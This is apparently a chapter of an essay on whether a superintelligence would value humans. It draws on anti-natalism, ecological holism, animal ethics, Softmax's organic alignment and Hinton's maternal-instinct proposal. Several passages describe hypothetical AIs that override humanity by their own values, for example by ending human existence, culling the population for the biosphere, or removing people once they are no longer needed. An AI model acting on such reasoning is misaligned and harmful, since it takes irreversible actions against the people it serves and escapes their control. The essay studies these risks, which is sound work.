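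The possibility of an unknown capacity is harder to assess, because nobody can say what it would be. Someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter can reject it. But people who think that several capacities matter have no clear reason to assume that humans have all of them. One of Schwitzgebel's readers rejects ranking altogether. On the view that God made humans in his image, human dignity is given and doesn't come in degrees.

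The way copies are counted could help humans or hurt them. Suppose a human counts a thousand times as much as a digital mind, and the 10<sup>15</sup> digital minds are a billion different minds, each running as a million identical copies. Humans then have 0.8 per cent of the total weight if every copy counts, but 99.99 per cent if each different mind counts only once. A technical decision about how to count copies could therefore matter much more than the decision to give humans a thousand times the weight.

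### A benevolent argument against human existence

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that comes to oppose human existence out of kindness. It respects our interests and knows that we want sentient beings to be happy. But when it studies living creatures, it finds that their bad experiences almost always outweigh their good ones.

The superintelligence also notices that suffering feels urgent in a way that happiness doesn't, and that most people think helping someone in pain is more important than making a contented person happier. It infers that preventing suffering is our higher value. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it decides that future people would be better off if they never existed. Metzinger argues that humans can't accept this because evolution has given us an "existence bias", a tendency to do almost anything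 to stay alive.

Metzinger wants to show that a well-meaning superintelligence could conceivably reach this conclusion, not to predict that one will. Anti-natalists, who think it is bad to bring people into existence, generally don't want to kill anyone, but they want people to stop having children. Humanity could therefore die out without anyone violating a right not to be killed, so people would also need a right to have children. Metzinger expects that people would go to war with such a system, which might then have to choose between giving up its plan and using force.

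The argument depends on the claim that life contains far more suffering than we realise, which Metzinger admits may be false. Even if it is true, a superintelligence might be able to change our brains so that our lives became worth living. That would be a better way to help people who want to live, although Metzinger points out that it would not end the suffering of wild animals.

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor objects that the AI considers only pleasant and unpleasant experiences and leaves out people's goals and what gives their lives meaning. A woman raising a child may have good reasons to go on living even if her bad days outnumber her good ones.

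Gloor also doubts that there is one correct way to teach ethics to an AI. If it learns our values from our choices, it will never discover an existence bias, because most of us choose to live. If it tries to work out what we would want with more knowledge and more consistent values, its designers have to decide how to resolve our inconsistencies, and their decision could determine the answer. We could forbid the AI in advance from concluding that humanity should end. Gloor sees the appeal of this, but he also wants moral inquiry to be able to reveal our blind spots, as it has in the past.

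The appeal to existence bias is an evolutionary debunking argument, which is meant to undermine a value by showing that evolution would have given it to us whether or not it was right. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that alignment approaches must be able to handle such arguments, because these arguments support drastic changes to human values.

This argument seems to apply equally to our hatred of pain, which evolution also gave us. If an evolutionary origin discredits the desire to live, it should discredit the hatred of pain too, and then the AI has no reason to prefer an empty planet. Metzinger can't reply that suffering is objectively bad, because he denies that there are objective moral facts. He can say that the AI is only making our existing values consistent, but the desire to live is one of those values.

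### Should humans mind being replaced?

Some prominent people in technology seem willing to let machines take our place. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed us all. He thinks it is arrogant to assume that our form of life should last forever, since we took the place of earlier forms ourselves. The Google co-founder Larry Page told Elon Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. When Musk said this would destroy humanity, Page accused him of favouring his own species.

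Yudkowsky and Soares, who quote both men in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, say that they too care about all kinds of minds, including ones that run on computer chips, and that humanity should build a superintelligence someday. But they think one built soon might not be conscious, and they doubt that even a conscious one would want to fill the universe with flourishing minds.

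Soares illustrates this with a story about an AI that burns humanity and the children of alien civilisations for fuel. It then fills galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are very complex, since no two puppets ever say the same thing, but nobody is left to watch them. This would be a terrible loss even to someone who didn't care whether the audience was human.

That is a strong reply to Page, because winning a competition for resources doesn't show that the winner is conscious, let alone that its life is worth living. But the reply depends on a prediction about what superintelligences would be like. Someone who expected them to be happy, kind and conscious could share Yudkowsky and Soares's concern for all minds and still welcome superintelligences as humanity's successors.

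Yudkowsky and Soares have another objection, which doesn't depend on that forecast. They say that killing everyone who stands in the way of a better future is how a supervillain behaves. They also deny that we have to choose between humans and other minds. If people stopped trying to build superintelligence for now, people alive today would be safer, and humanity would have time to learn how to create minds that would make the future better. Humans can still choose to stop, but it would be too late once a superintelligence existed and had to decide between eight billion people and a trillion happier successors.

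## Concern for ecosystems and other living wholes

A superintelligence might also care about living wholes, such as a forest, a species or the biosphere, and not only about individuals. Suppose a disease kills a thousand deer. If they belonged to a herd of 100,000, the herd will recover, but if they were the last of their kind, the species is gone. The deer lose just as much either way. Anyone who thinks the extinction is worse, even if no person or animal ever misses the species, values the species itself as well as its members.

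A system that valued the biosphere might not look after humans, even though we are part of it. We damage the biosphere more than any other species does, and people who value living wholes often sacrifice some members to protect the whole. Conservationists shoot feral goats, for example, to save endangered plants.

### The land ethic, deep ecology and Gaia

*The Land Ethic* (Leopold, 1949) begins with Odysseus, who came home from the Trojan War and hanged a dozen of his slave girls on one rope. Nobody asked whether this was right, because the girls were property. Aldo Leopold, an American conservationist, thought people still regarded land as property in this sense. He wanted to widen the moral community to include soils, waters, plants and animals, so that humans would be ordinary members of it rather than its conquerors.

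Leopold asked for respect both for the other members and for the community as such. But his best-known rule, near the end of his essay, mentions only the community. Under this rule, an action is right if it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the community of living things, and wrong if it doesn't. Callicott admits in *The land ethic* that the individual members gradually drop out of Leopold's essay. He explains that conservationists work to save populations and ecosystems, and often have to kill individual animals to do it.

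Individuals then matter according to what they contribute to the whole. The lecture notes *Leopold's Land Ethic* give the example of a longleaf pine forest, where a deer contributes far less than an endangered red-cockaded woodpecker. By this standard, most humans would probably matter less than the deer.

The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess introduced the term "deep ecology" in 1973. He contrasted it with a shallow environmentalism that fights pollution mainly for the health and affluence of people in rich countries. Naess thought of organisms as knots in a net, each defined by its relations to the others, and held that in principle all of them have an equal right to live and flourish. In 1984 he and George Sessions drew up an eight-point platform for the movement. One point is that human life can flourish with a much smaller population, and that other life needs the population to shrink.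 Naess and Sessions accepted that this would take a long time, but a superintelligence that adopted their goal might try to shrink the population faster.

The Gaia hypothesis, which the chemist James Lovelock developed in the 1970s with the biologist Lynn Margulis, holds that living things and their surroundings form a system that keeps the planet fit for life. Plants and soil microbes, for instance, speed up the weathering of rock, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air and cools the planet. This is a scientific claim, and someone could accept it without thinking that Gaia matters for its own sake. A superintelligence that did value Gaia for its own sake would have little reason to protect humans in particular, since the system worked for billions of years before humans existed.

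### Regan's charge and Callicott's reply

*Inherit the Wasteland* points out that a holist who would cull deer to protect a forest has to explain why humans are exempt. Humans threaten far more than one forest. William Aiken wrote in 1984 that, on this view, our species would have a duty to eliminate 90 per cent of its numbers. Tom Regan, a philosopher who defended the rights of individual animals, had already called the land ethic "environmental fascism" because it sacrifices the individual for the good of the whole.

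A superintelligence could often protect ecosystems without killing anybody. Farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, most of it for livestock. If the system could make food in factories, it could return much of that land to the wild and leave people better fed. Leopold gives examples of people who lived on land without ruining it, such as the Pueblo Indians of the American Southwest. But feeding and rehousing eight billion people takes more effort than killing them. A system that cared only about the biosphere would have no reason to make that effort unless people fought back or were useful to it.

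Callicott, who had defended a harsh version of holism in 1980, later answered that Regan and Aiken misread Leopold. Leopold described each new stage of ethics as an accretion, or an addition to the earlier stages. Someone who becomes a citizen of a republic has to pay taxes but still has to look after her children. Callicott argues that duties to the biosphere likewise add to the duty to respect human rights and don't replace it.

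These duties can conflict, so Callicott proposes two principles for ranking them:

1. Duties to older and more intimate communities come before duties to newer and more impersonal ones.
2. Duties that arise from stronger interests come before duties that arise from weaker ones.

The second principle can overrule the first. Parents should normally put their own children ahead of other people's, but they shouldn't buy their children luxuries while other children in the town go hungry.

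Callicott applies the principles to a vote on whether to protect the old forests of the Pacific Northwest. Protecting them would put 10,000 loggers out of work. The first principle favours the loggers because they are human, but the second favours the forest. The forest and its spotted owls face destruction, which Callicott compares to genocide, while the loggers would lose only a livelihood, for which the public could compensate them.

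Callicott adds that if the choice were between thousands of loggers' lives and millions of old trees, the loggers would come first. This is only partly reassuring, because he is now weighing people against individual trees rather than against the forest as a community. He doesn't say whether people should die to save the forest itself, and his discussion of an example from Jean-Paul Sartre leaves the answer unclear. In the example, a young man in occupied France must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French forces. Callicott thinks the man should go, even though he may die, because France's existence is at stake and his mother would suffer only despair. If she were Jewish and the Nazis would murder her without his help, Callicott thinks he should stay, so one life can apparently outweigh a whole country. But one soldier makes almost no difference to whether France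 survives, whereas a superintelligence might be able to save or destroy the whole biosphere alone.

### Would a machine inherit the nearer duties?

In his reply, Callicott assumes that whoever adopts the land ethic already has a family, neighbours and a country. His account of where duties come from is largely Charles Darwin's. In it, moral feeling began with the affection between parents and offspring, which held small groups together, and it spread as clans merged into tribes and tribes into nations. The land ethic is the latest addition to the duties that arose this way. A superintelligence would have no such history, and might acquire the land ethic without any of the earlier duties. Regan's charge could therefore be true of a machine that had learned only Leopold's rule, even if it is unfair to Leopold.

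An AI arguably belongs to the human community, because it learned from human writing and works with people every day. But it might belong to a more intimate community with other AIs, especially copies of itself. If so, Callicott's first principle would require it to put AIs ahead of humans.

Leopold's own account of membership is no safer for us. He thought all ethics rested on belonging to a community of interdependent parts. An early AI depends on people to make its chips and run its power stations, but a superintelligence with robots to do that work would not. It would depend on the biosphere even less, since it wouldn't eat or breathe.

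Developers could train a superintelligence to respect human rights first and protect ecosystems second, whatever communities it belonged to. This might protect people very well, but the protection would come from the training. If the machine began to question this order of priorities, the developers could not rely on Callicott's theory to explain why it should keep to them.

Leopold also favored restraint because he thought conquerors defeat themselves by assuming, always wrongly, that they know how a community works and which of its members are worthless. This is a good argument against a human government that wants to redesign nature, but a weaker one against a superintelligence, which might understand ecosystems far better than we do. Leopold suspected, however, that nobody would ever understand them fully.

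### A wetland and 10,000 livelihoods

Suppose 10,000 people farm beside a wetland and pump water from it. If they keep pumping, the wetland will dry out and a frog species that lives nowhere else will go extinct. A superintelligence can stop the pumps and find the farmers homes and work elsewhere. Moving would lower each farmer's well-being by 20 units, a total loss of 200,000.

An anthropocentric system counts only people, so the frog affects its decision only if people care about it. The wetland also protects a city of a million people from floods. If this protection is worth 0.1 units to each of them, the city gains 100,000 units from keeping the wetland. That is less than the farmers would lose, so the system leaves the pumps running. If the protection were worth 0.3 units to each person, the system would stop the pumps.

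A sentientist system also counts the animals' welfare. Suppose five million fish, frogs and birds live in the wetland and each has a life worth 0.1 units to it. Saving the wetland is then worth 600,000 units, including the city's 100,000, and the system stops the pumps. But suppose the animals' lives contain slightly more suffering than pleasure and are worth minus 0.1 units each. Draining the wetland would then prevent 500,000 units of suffering while the city lost 100,000, so the system would have a reason to drain it even if nobody wanted to farm there.

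A holist system stops the pumps because the wetland would otherwise die, and it doesn't weigh the farmers' losses. A system that follows Callicott's nested-community rules also stops the pumps, for the same reason that he would protect the forest, but it owes the farmers compensation.

The rules' results differ more if the farmers have nowhere to go and would die without the water, losing 100 units each, or a million in total. The table compares the two versions.

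| Rule | If the farmers would have to move | If the farmers would die |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropocentric | They stay, unless the city needs the wetland more | They live |
| Sentientist, adding up well-being | They move if the animals' lives are good, and stay if those lives are bad | They live, but would die if the wetland held ten million animals with good lives |
| Holist | They move, with or without help | They die |
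| Nested communities | They move and receive compensation | They probably live, though Callicott's principles leave some doubt |

The farmers do best under the anthropocentric rule. The nested rules come second and are the only ones in the table that save both the wetland and the farmers' lives whenever both can be saved. But they are the hardest to give to a machine, because somebody has to decide which communities are nearest and how to compare the strength of a person's interest with a wetland's.

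### Ecosystems against wild animals

The sentientist system's reason to drain the wetland comes from an old dispute between environmentalists and animal liberationists. In 1980 Callicott described animal liberation as a "hyper-egalitarianism" in *Animal Liberation*, and in 1984 the philosopher Mark Sagoff argued that the two groups could not be allies. Sagoff pointed out that wild animals fare even worse than animals on factory farms, since they starve, freeze, catch diseases and eat one another alive. He argued that if we have a duty to prevent animal suffering wherever we can, we ought to turn wilderness areas into humanely managed farms. Environmentalists want to preserve those areas, including their wolves and hard winters.

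Later writers, including the philosopher Oscar Horta, have argued that the problem is worse than it looks because most animals die very young. A female cod can lay millions of eggs in a season. In a stable population, only about two of the young a pair produces in its lifetime survive to breed, and most of the others starve or get eaten soon after hatching. Nobody knows whether a newly hatched cod can feel anything. If it can, bad lives may greatly outnumber good ones in the sea.

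Singer usually answered that we should leave wild animals alone because our interference would probably do more harm than good. This was sensible advice for humans, who have a poor record of managing nature, but it depends on our ignorance, as Leopold's warning to conquerors does. A superintelligence might be able to control deer numbers with contraceptives instead of wolves, or gradually replace predators with plant-eaters. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argued in 2010 that we would have a reason to replace predators in this way if we could do it without an ecological disaster.

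Callicott later tried to reconcile the two sides. He argued that farm animals and pets belong to a mixed community with humans, who therefore owe them decent treatment. Wild animals belong to a community in which eating and being eaten are normal, so nobody has a duty to rescue a deer from a wolf. In a 1998 exchange with the philosopher Dale Jamieson, Callicott said that his own approach starts from communities, while Jamieson's starts from a conventional modern theory of ethics. Jamieson thought that someone who cares about sentient beings can also value ecosystems, because animals and people depend on ecosystems and people treasure them.

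These two approaches often agree in practice. Both imply that factory farming is wrong, since it harms animals and pollutes rivers. But they differ on what a superintelligence should do once it could feed every deer and stop every wolf from killing. Callicott would tell it to leave the wolves alone. Jamieson's approach gives it a reason to intervene if the suffering it could prevent mattered more than what people and animals would lose.

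Concern for individual animals can conflict with concern for ecosystems. A system that cares about individual animals may feed deer and eliminate the wolves that hunt them, but it may do neither if it comes to care about ecosystems instead. People often imagine moral progress as a circle that grows to include humanity, then animals, then all of nature, and developers who want an AI to have this broader concern need to decide what it should do when the interests of animals and ecosystems conflict, including whether it should leave wolves to hunt.

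### Lovelock's electronic life

In *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock argued that superintelligent machines would want to keep the biosphere alive because their own survival would depend on it. He expected them to think up to 10,000 times faster than we do and to regard us roughly as we regard plants. But he thought that on a planet covered mostly by ocean, electronic life could not survive surface temperatures much above 50 degrees Celsius, which is also about the limit for most living things. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and the biosphere helps to keep the Earth cool. Lovelock concluded that the machines would work with living things to keep it cool, and that they were therefore unlikely to go to war with humans.

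The basic physics is simple. A planet warms until it gives off as much energy as it absorbs from the Sun. If S is the strength of sunlight at the Earth, a is the share that the Earth reflects, and σ is a physical constant, the temperature at which the two balance is:

T = [S(1 − a) / 4σ]<sup>1/4</sup>

With S at 1,361 watts per square metre and a at 0.3, T is about 255 kelvin, or minus 18 degrees Celsius. Greenhouse gases raise the average surface temperature to about 15 degrees. The Sun brightens by roughly 10 per cent every billion years. Because T depends on the fourth root of S, that brightening raises T by only 2.4 per cent, or about 6 degrees. Extra water vapour would then add a good deal more warming, so Lovelock was right that the Earth will eventually overheat if nothing compensates.

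But a billion years is a very long time, especially for a mind that thinks thousands of times faster than ours. A superintelligence that needed to cool the planet could also do it without living things. To block 1 per cent of the sunlight, a sunshade would have to cover about 1.5 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Mongolia. It could sit about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, where the gravity of the Earth and the Sun would keep it roughly in line with them. Such a sunshade would be huge for us but tiny next to the Dyson sphere in the earlier calculations.

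The biosphere's cooling also has a limit, because it works partly by removing carbon dioxide, which plants need. Lovelock and Michael Whitfield calculated in 1982 that plants would run short of carbon dioxide in about 100 million years, though later researchers estimated around a billion. A machine that wanted a cool planet for longer than that would need another method anyway.

Machines could also overheat the Earth themselves. If they ran fusion reactors on the ground and gave off waste heat equal to 10 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, they would warm it by the same 6 degrees, and could do it in decades. Forests and algae could not prevent this. The obvious solution for the machines is to move their computers into space, where there is more sunlight and more room to get rid of heat. They would then have no need to keep the Earth cool.

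Even if Lovelock was right that the machines would stay, they would not necessarily keep humans. Plants, algae and microbes cool the planet, while humans are currently warming it by burning fossil fuels. The machines wouldn't need most other species either. Leopold doubted that more than 5 per cent of the 22,000 higher plants and animals native to Wisconsin had any economic use, and machines that needed living things only to cool the planet might find even fewer of them useful.

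### Cells in a body

The AI company Softmax wants humans and AIs to become parts of one whole, so that neither regards the other as an outsider. Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming service Twitch, founded it with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. Softmax's *Align to flourish*, a statement from April 2025, calls the idea "organic alignment" and models it on the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do different jobs but share the goal of keeping the organism healthy.

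Softmax contrasts this with control, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. Control fails when the person or the rules are wrong, and this will happen more often with a more intelligent AI. The company therefore trains simple agents together in game-like worlds, hoping they will learn to work as small groups. Each successful group would become a larger agent and learn to cooperate with other groups, and so on until the agents could join with humans.

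Bodies, however, discard cells all the time. An adult replaces roughly 330 billion of them a day, and a baby has separate fingers only because the cells between them died before birth. This is good for the body but not for those cells. A commenter on *Alignment first, intelligence later*, a post in praise of Softmax, similarly objected that organically aligned AIs might come to see humans as parasites on the greater whole. The commenter could find nothing from Softmax that addressed this danger.

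Softmax's supporters can point to two partial answers. Someone replying on Softmax's behalf to another critic of the post said the aim was an AI that cares about the survival of the greater whole "and of its parts including itself". *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup focused on organic alignment* quotes an interview in which Shear said that the members of the whole would be peers who keep their individual identity. Both are good aims, but neither comes from the comparison with a body, where cells are not peers and the organism doesn't care about each one. Softmax observes that an organism's goals are more than the sum of its cells' goals. Concern for the parts would therefore have to be an additional aim.

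Shear accepts that organic alignment can go wrong. In an exchange reproduced in the same post, he says that its failures look like cancer, whereas failures of control look like coups. A body needs an immune system to deal with cells that stop cooperating, and he thinks a society of AIs would need something similar. He regards endless growth as a form of cancer, so an AI that tried to take over everything would already be cancerous. This principle would be useful for restraining AIs, but the human population has grown from one billion to eight billion in a little over two centuries, so an immune system built on it might treat humans as a cancer too.

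His critic in the exchange worries that the immune system would give a false sense of security if attacking were much easier than defending. The critic also asks whether agents trained in this way would adopt cooperative values or cooperate only while it benefited them. Cells have little choice but to cooperate, since a liver cell, for example, cannot survive for long outside the body. But a superintelligence that no longer needed people could leave the partnership or remove them from it.

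### Sharing a society with machines

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, also want humans and superintelligences to share a larger whole, but they model it on a society rather than a body. They see no reason why a superintelligence would keep to conventional human values, so they think humans and AIs should shape new values together, which would require humans to change too. Under their draft principles, people would respect life and the privacy of AIs, AIs would be altruistic and keep people safe, and both would respect each other's rights and autonomy.

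A society can protect its members better than a body protects its cells, because it can give each of them rights. But the members would keep revising the society's values, and the AIs would be much better than the humans at arguing, planning and persuading. Zeng and colleagues want humans to make the ultimate decisions and to set red lines that AIs may not cross, such as rules about human safety. They also expect that humans won't be able to oversee a superintelligence effectively. So they rely on developing self-awareness and empathy in AI while people can still control it, so that it will later want to respect the red lines.

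They admit that nothing guarantees harmony, and that the arrangement would fail if either side failed to do its part. They think a superintelligence would have good reasons to live peacefully with us if humans do theirs. But it might not act on those reasons, and a system without empathy might not find them good.

*Positive Alignment*, a May 2026 paper whose contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, makes a related argument about current AI development. It proposes that AI should actively support "human and ecological flourishing" as well as avoid harm. It also argues that a definition of flourishing that counts only humans is becoming harder to defend, because scientists keep finding signs of sentience in more animals, including some invertebrates. In addition, economic growth that benefits people can destroy ecosystems, and AI systems may come to have interests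 that count.

*Positive Alignment* treats animal welfare and ecosystem conservation as two things to weigh against human prosperity. It doesn't discuss what to do when welfare and conservation conflict with each other, as they do in Sagoff's wilderness. It recommends frameworks that assess an animal's physical and mental condition. These would help an AI decide how to treat a pig, but not whether to save the wetland, which has no mental condition to assess.

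The proposal also gives users and local communities the main say over what their AI systems should aim for, because its contributors fear that a single authority would impose one idea of the good life on everyone. This sensibly protects people who disagree with one another. But frogs and wetlands cannot take part in these decisions, so they would get only as much protection as the people involved wanted to give them.

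## How humans treat weaker beings, as evidence

People already decide how much protection frogs and wetlands get, because no other species has so much power over the rest. Human history is the only observed case of how highly capable minds treat much weaker ones. Hopeful and pessimistic writers on AI both cite it, and both can point to real facts.

### What people do to animals and nature

People slaughtered almost 88 billion land animals for food in 2024, most of them chickens, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data. That is about eleven for every person alive. The total rose by 1.85 per cent in a year, more than twice as fast as the human population.

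Fish are harder to count because official statistics record only their weight. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) puts the number killed in 2019 at about 124 billion. *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024) gives an average catch of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion a year from 2000 to 2019. These figures come from different years, but together they suggest that people kill about 150 to 300 animals a year for each human being.

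People also spend money on protecting nature, though far less than they spend on activities that damage it. *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026), a report from the UN Environment Programme, counts $7.3 trillion spent on harmful activities in 2023, including fossil fuel subsidies and investment in high-impact industries. About $220 billion went into solutions that work with nature. To meet the world's targets, that sum would have to reach $571 billion a year by 2030, or about 0.5 per cent of world output. The UK government's *Biodiversity Finance Trends Dashboard 2025* (2025) uses a different measure and puts the shortfall at $700 billion a year. The Nature Conservancy's *Finance for nature is rising. Now it must scale* (2026) reports that funding from developed to developing countries specifically for biodiversity more than doubled, from $8.2 billion in 2019 to $18.9 billion in 2024.

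By August 2026, protected and conserved areas covered 18.45 per cent of land and inland waters and 10.03 per cent of the sea, according to Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas* (2026). The goal is 30 per cent by 2030. Some of this protection exists mainly on paper. Protected Planet found in 2024 that only 5.7 per cent of the ocean lay in protected areas that were operating. On the high seas, which belong to no country, IUCN, the international conservation union, puts coverage at 1.66 per cent.

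Wildlife has still declined steeply. The conservation organisation WWF's *Living Planet Report 2024* found that the wildlife populations scientists monitor shrank by an average of 73 per cent between 1970 and 2020. This doesn't mean that 73 per cent of animals or species have gone. If a flock of 10,000 birds stays the same size while a population of 50 frogs shrinks to five, the simple average is a 45 per cent fall, although fewer than one animal in 200 has disappeared. The UN-backed biodiversity panel IPBES estimated in 2019 that about a million species were at risk of extinction.

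Horses show what can happen when a species stops being useful. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors had taken over their work. Owners had nothing against horses, but they sold many for slaughter and bred fewer. Numbers have since recovered to roughly seven million, about a quarter of the 1915 figure, mostly because people like riding and owning horses. Unlike horses, humans control their own breeding, so if machines took all our jobs, our numbers wouldn't fall as the horses' did unless the machines also took our food or land.

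### Two readings of the same record

Christiano's hopeful argument requires humans to spend only a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. A millionth of world output is about $114 million a year. International funding for biodiversity is about 165 times that, and the wider total of $220 billion is about 1,900 times. Much of this money is spent for people's benefit, since wetlands prevent floods and forests attract tourists. But if even a hundredth of the $220 billion were spent for the animals' sake, that would still be about 19 times what Christiano's argument requires.

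One objection is that any species could look at its own quirks and expect other minds to share them. If humans predicted that AIs would like music because humans do, they would be choosing which trait to predict only because they already have it. Christiano replies that any species about to build a superintelligence would want to know whether the superintelligence would be kind, even if the species wasn't kind itself, so kindness wasn't picked just because humans happen to have it.

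Critics can accept all of this and still find the record alarming, because humans do much more harm than good. A man who gives a dollar a week to a donkey sanctuary and spends thirty on medicine made from donkey skin cares a little about donkeys, but they would be better off without him. The ratio of harm to help in the UN's figures for nature is about the same.

Christiano replies that people kill cows because they get something substantial out of it, and wouldn't do so for an arbitrarily small gain. A superintelligence is unlikely to want to eat us, so our position would be less like that of chickens than that of orangutans, whose forest is in the way of a plantation. Humans have treated such animals badly too, and have declined to give up even half a per cent of their income to do better. But half a per cent is about eleven million times the share of the Sun's output that Earth needs,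 and a species that won't give up half a per cent might well give up a share that small.

But people often don't bother to be kind even when it would take almost no effort. Few drivers slow down for moths, because most never think about the moths at all. This is the critics' strongest point. A tiny amount of concern for every weak creature might save us, but human concern is very uneven, and a creature outside the favoured group can get none. Many people treat a dog as a member of the family and eat pigs, though pigs are not obviously less intelligent or less able to suffer.

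### Has the moral circle grown with knowledge and wealth?

If human concern spreads as people learn more and grow richer, a superintelligence with far more knowledge and resources might extend its concern further still. Some evidence supports the trend. Leach and colleagues (2023) found that over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, words for moral concern became more closely associated in written language with words for people, animals and the environment. But this is evidence about how people write rather than how they treat animals, and factory farming developed during much of the same period.

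Psychologists have a more direct measure. *Moral expansiveness short form* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) defines moral expansiveness as the extent to which people think a range of entities, human and non-human, deserve moral concern. On the full scale, each person places 30 entities, including relatives, villains, animals and plants, in one of three rings or outside them all. An entity scores three points in the inner ring and none outside all three, so totals range from 0 to 90.

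For *Moral expansiveness around the world* (2023), Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues gave this scale to more than 6,000 people, mostly university students, in 36 countries. The average score was about 46. Differences between countries accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation, and national wealth, prosperity and democracy had no clear connection with the size of people's circles. Within a country, people who trusted others more tended to have slightly larger circles. The samples leaned towards richer countries, and comparing countries today can't show what happens as one country grows rich. Still, if wealth reliably widened concern, we would expect some sign of it here.

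The total score also doesn't show who is in the moral circle. Kirkland and her colleagues mention earlier research in which some people gave animals and ecosystems more moral worth than human outsiders. A superintelligence could likewise have a very large circle with humans near its edge.

People don't always come to care about more beings as they grow up, either. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which children aged five to nine chose between saving people and saving animals. The children tended to save two dogs over one person, whereas adults saved one person over a hundred dogs. In the United States and Germany, young children were also more likely than older ones to think that a bystander must help a stranger. In Uganda this view grew stronger with age, so culture clearly has a large influence on it.

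These results measure judgements, and behaviour may differ. Marshall and her colleagues also cite studies in which older children give more of their stickers to strangers. But the judgements count against the view, suggested by Singer's escalator, that concern for distant beings comes from better reasoning, because adults reason better than six-year-olds but care less about dogs.

Whole societies can also narrow the circle of beings they care about. German Jews had equal citizenship from 1871, and Germany in 1933 was one of the best-educated countries in the world. Its government took that citizenship away in 1935 and later murdered millions of people. Some exclusions are so complete that we no longer see them as losses. Many ancient societies thought their most serious duties were to gods, ancestors and sacred places, which most people in rich countries now ignore. People may never have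 stopped caring about gods, and only stopped believing in them. But a superintelligence might exclude us for a similar reason, for example if it decided that biological brains lack whatever makes a being matter.

Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes about AI, argued in June 2025 that costs and benefits have driven most of the expansion of moral concern, and that principle has contributed only modestly. He was responding to the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks more intelligent agents tend to behave more ethically. McCluskey gives at least a 90 per cent chance that the world will belong to entities that cooperate with one another under an ethical system at least as advanced as ours. He is much less sure that they will cooperate with humans.

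His main reason is the way people treat cats and chickens. Most people know about the ethical objections to factory farming, but the price of meat seems to influence them more. He thinks greater intelligence hasn't improved how humans treat animals like these, while greater wealth has improved it a little. He also points out that we judge the growth of the moral circle by our present standards, so a passing fashion would look like real progress.

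McCluskey's account, if right, is only partly reassuring for humans. On his account, kindness tends to appear when it takes up very little of someone's wealth, as kindness to us would for a superintelligence. But wealth also lets people buy more of what harms animals. The number of animals slaughtered per person is still rising, and demand for cheap chicken has so far grown much faster than willingness to pay for happier chickens.

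*Beyond the Expanding Circle* (Ruiz, 2026) argues for a pluralist account of moral progress, in which including more beings in the moral circle is only one part. McCluskey gives the example of children, who are as firmly inside the circle as anyone. But during his lifetime, parents have increasingly stopped them from wandering on their own, as if they were zoo animals whose keepers put safety ahead of happiness. He doesn't find it hard to imagine an AI treating adults the same way.

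### Humans in the service of ants

A powerful carer might also have ideas about our welfare that we could never have thought of. Conitzer explores this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* by reversing the usual comparison. He supposes that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and he writes seven short memoirs by the servants, who follow a different rule in each.

| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
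|---|---|
| Tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters | They never study disease, and the colonies die of one |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing an anteater near a colony | They breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies |
| The same old tasks, with free time for science | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
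| Tell the ants what they have learned, without stepping in | They can't explain infection to an ant |
| Use their science, but only through actions an ant would recognise | They lead sick ants away but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves the ant hills and their surroundings as they are | They fill planet after planet with humans who defend the ants, while the ants can never leave Earth |
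| Whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans understand | A council decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light |

Conitzer doesn't find any of these completely satisfactory. If the humans keep to what ants can understand, the fungus wins. If they use everything they know, they have to decide what ants would think about relativity, and there may be no answer, because an ant that could follow the question would be a very different creature. The council might give up and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain. That could be kind, but the humans would be acting on their own view of what is good for ants.

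Soares raised a similar problem in his debate with Christiano. He asked whether an AI that wants to satisfy the preferences of weaker beings should let a baby grow up. The baby has no opinion about this, and the adult it would become doesn't exist yet.

The comparison with ants may exaggerate our helplessness. We can't explain a fungus to an ant, but a patient can sensibly agree to take an antifungal without understanding the chemistry, as long as someone she trusts tells her what it will do to her. Most of what people want from a superintelligence, such as not dying of a disease, is easy to express in human terms. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will never get so far ahead that we can't usefully comment on its decisions, but he sees no good reason to be confident of it. He notes that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. So the danger is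 greatest when we can't understand the consequences of a choice, and not only the method. An AI that cared about us would then have to guess what we would want, and we couldn't tell whether it had guessed well.

### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on artificial neural networks, said at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that a baby and its mother were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. To help humans live safely with a stronger AI, he proposed giving it something like a maternal instinct, but admitted that he didn't know how to do it.

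He developed the idea further in Toronto in spring 2026, where he said that developers should make AIs care more about us than about themselves, according to the Canadian technology site BetaKit. He said such AIs would want people to be happy and to realise what one of his slides called "their full but rather limited potential", and would be our only protection against rogue AIs. He described the proposal as "the best I can do here, so far".

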